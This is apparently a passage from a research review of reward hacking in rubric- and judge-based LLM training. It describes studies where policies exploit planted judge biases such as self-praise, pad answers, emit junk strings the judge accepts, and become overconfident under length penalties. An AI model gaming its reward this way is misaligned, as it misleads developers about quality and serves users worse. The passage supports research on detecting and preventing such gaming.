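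This test was idealised because the researchers calculated the effect of training instead of running it, and each label replaced the judge's score for one particular answer. A real judge would have to apply what it learned from a few labels to new questions. The theory behind the method also assumes that the judge is never too far from the truth. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't verify this. Reviewers who enjoy flattery could also label it as good.

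### Writing the criteria down

A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, and a developer can change it without new preference data. But the judge can apply the criteria wrongly, and the rubric can omit something that matters.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied errors by the judge by planting biases. One judge scored responses against a rubric, and a second added half a point whenever it found a chosen feature. The features were specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of prompts, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

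The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature tended to appear in good responses early in training. One run began exploiting phrases of blessing at step 68, while both self-praise runs took more than 450 steps. Self-praise did the most harm. The policy trained on health questions with that bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bias and 42.8 before any training. Scores on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard often barely fell, perhaps because its LLM judge also rewards some of the same features.

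Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where reward hacking starts. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, but it was tested on runs with a single planted bias, and it doesn't repair the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three models on their panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

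Using a better judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The stopping signal described earlier kept improving until the end of training, so it would not have revealed this problem.

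About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% to correctness and things it should avoid. The policy could therefore score higher by adding material, much as the reward in the earlier medicine example favoured more sentences on benefits. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and patients may not share the panel's preference for shorter answers. Adding criteria against padding and errors would probably help, but it is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead.

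Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make fixed criteria harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. Within a step, they scored every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stayed comparable. A stock phrase or format then no longer earns reward every time. The method requires no extra calls to the judge.

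As Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, a stronger judge scored it on a separate benchmark. Its score peaked at 67.5 and averaged 50.4 late in training. With half the criteria dropped, the peak was 69.8 and the late average was 57.4. On medical questions, the late gain was only 2 points. Dropping criteria therefore reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it, and stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing to train with criteria dropped. However, finding that peak required regular checks by a judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

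### Choosing a reward for each request

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent built on GPT-5 examines each request and picks a reward from a library. If none fits, the agent searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model, or writes a program to check the answer. The system tests each new reward before adding it to the library.

When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on maths, coding, translation and chat together, RLAR raised its average score across the test sets from 37.8 to 41.7. Using GPT-5 as the judge for every task gave 39.9, and rewards that the researchers chose by hand for each task gave 33.6. RLAR also used about 80% fewer API tokens than the GPT-5 judge. The average for Qwen3-8B rose by 62%, but that model scored only 32% on easy maths problems before training, so part of its gain probably came from learning to present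 answers in the form the checker expected.

The gains came mostly from tasks with checkable answers. On chat, Llama's score fell from 69.0 to 67.0, while training with the GPT-5 judge raised it to 71.3. An agent can match a request to the best available reward, but it can't find a good reward for humour if none exists. The rubrics Think-as-Locals generates for each prompt have a similar limit.

### Removing a known bias

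When developers notice that a reward favours long answers, they can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed that this can replace one bias with another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on this reward:

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

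Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. The reward model has learned several features that tend to accompany good answers, including length and a confident tone.
2. The penalty makes length expensive. With λ at 8, a 20-token warning that the answer may be wrong costs 1.6 points of reward.
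3. The policy drops such warnings, which saves the penalty and makes the answer sound more confident.
4. The reward model still favours confidence, so further training pushes the policy in that direction, whether or not its answers are right.

The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that shorter answers left the model less room to work out the facts. Either way, the penalty did harm that measuring length could not detect.

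Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a correction that worked from one that replaced one bias with another, even if the true quality of every response is known. The same corrected reward can succeed with one starting model and fail with another, because each produces different responses during training. To check a correction, developers therefore have to optimise a policy against the corrected reward, at least briefly, and then measure the policy's accuracy along with other features such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had been reported with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

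Other corrections have run into related problems. In experiments by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a reward model that separated length from quality still lost gold score during PPO. Larson's filter for laughter blocked "lol" but missed several emoji. Even a broad check covers only the features on its list, so a bias can move to a feature that nobody measures.

### Predicting which flaw training will find

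LLM judges have many flaws, and a developer may not have time to fix them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, developed a way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They studied judges that check answers to maths problems against a reference answer. These judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. The researchers therefore multiplied two rates, both measured before training, to get a score they call exposure:

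exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The method multiplies how often a pattern appears by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, then by the number of responses per training step, which was 256. If a pattern appears in 1% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about 1.5 responses per step earn an undeserved reward. For a second pattern that appears in 3% of responses and is accepted 30% of the time, the figure is about 2.3. The method therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge is twice as likely to accept the first.

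In 36 main training runs with seven judges, the policy exploited a pattern in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of the 12, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only 2. The researchers also recorded predictions before ten further runs and correctly named the first exploited pattern in nine. In four of those ten runs, they had blocked one pattern by rule to imitate a repair, and they correctly predicted what the policy would exploit instead in three of the four.

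The audit samples only about 5% as many responses from the policy as one training run does. But the researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training. When they did not, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, and the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps. Real loopholes may start out too rare to measure and emerge only in longer runs. The method also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs another pattern took over later.

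Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most answers to a problem are wrong, a trick that earns reward scores well above the rest of its group, and GRPO reinforces it strongly. Developers could therefore check the hardest prompts first, or leave out those that the policy almost never solves, though the policy would then learn less from hard problems.

### Qualities that nobody has listed

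Many of these remedies work only after someone has identified a quality or a flaw. A rubric needs criteria, a length penalty needs a feature to penalise, and the exposure score needs a list of patterns to test on the judge. Rubric dropout and RLAR rely on available criteria and reward models. Gating protects a main goal only if the developer already has a reward for it. Lowering the weight on hearts did not protect follow-up questions, which none of Meta's rewards counted.

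KL penalties and early stopping can preserve a quality that the reward model's criteria omit, but they can't add one the language model lacks. An ensemble of reward models can help if some of its members happen to detect the quality, though members with similar training will often miss the same things.

Comparing excellent responses, as in *Chasing the Tail*, can reveal a criterion that nobody had thought of. The model making the comparison has to describe the difference in words, and a judge has to be able to check it, so the method is better suited to catching a missing medical test than a difference in a joke's timing. Judging responses without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, can also show that responses got worse in a way the rubric doesn't measure, but the developer still has to work out what was lost and how to reward it.

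Envelope sampling is the most promising of these remedies for unlisted qualities, because reviewers see the kinds of response training is likely to produce and can object to problems nobody anticipated. The experiments did not test this directly, because the clinical reference model was instructed to flag fabricated findings and the trivia questions had known answers. Reviewers who read one response at a time could also miss repetition across responses, such as the frequent mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models.
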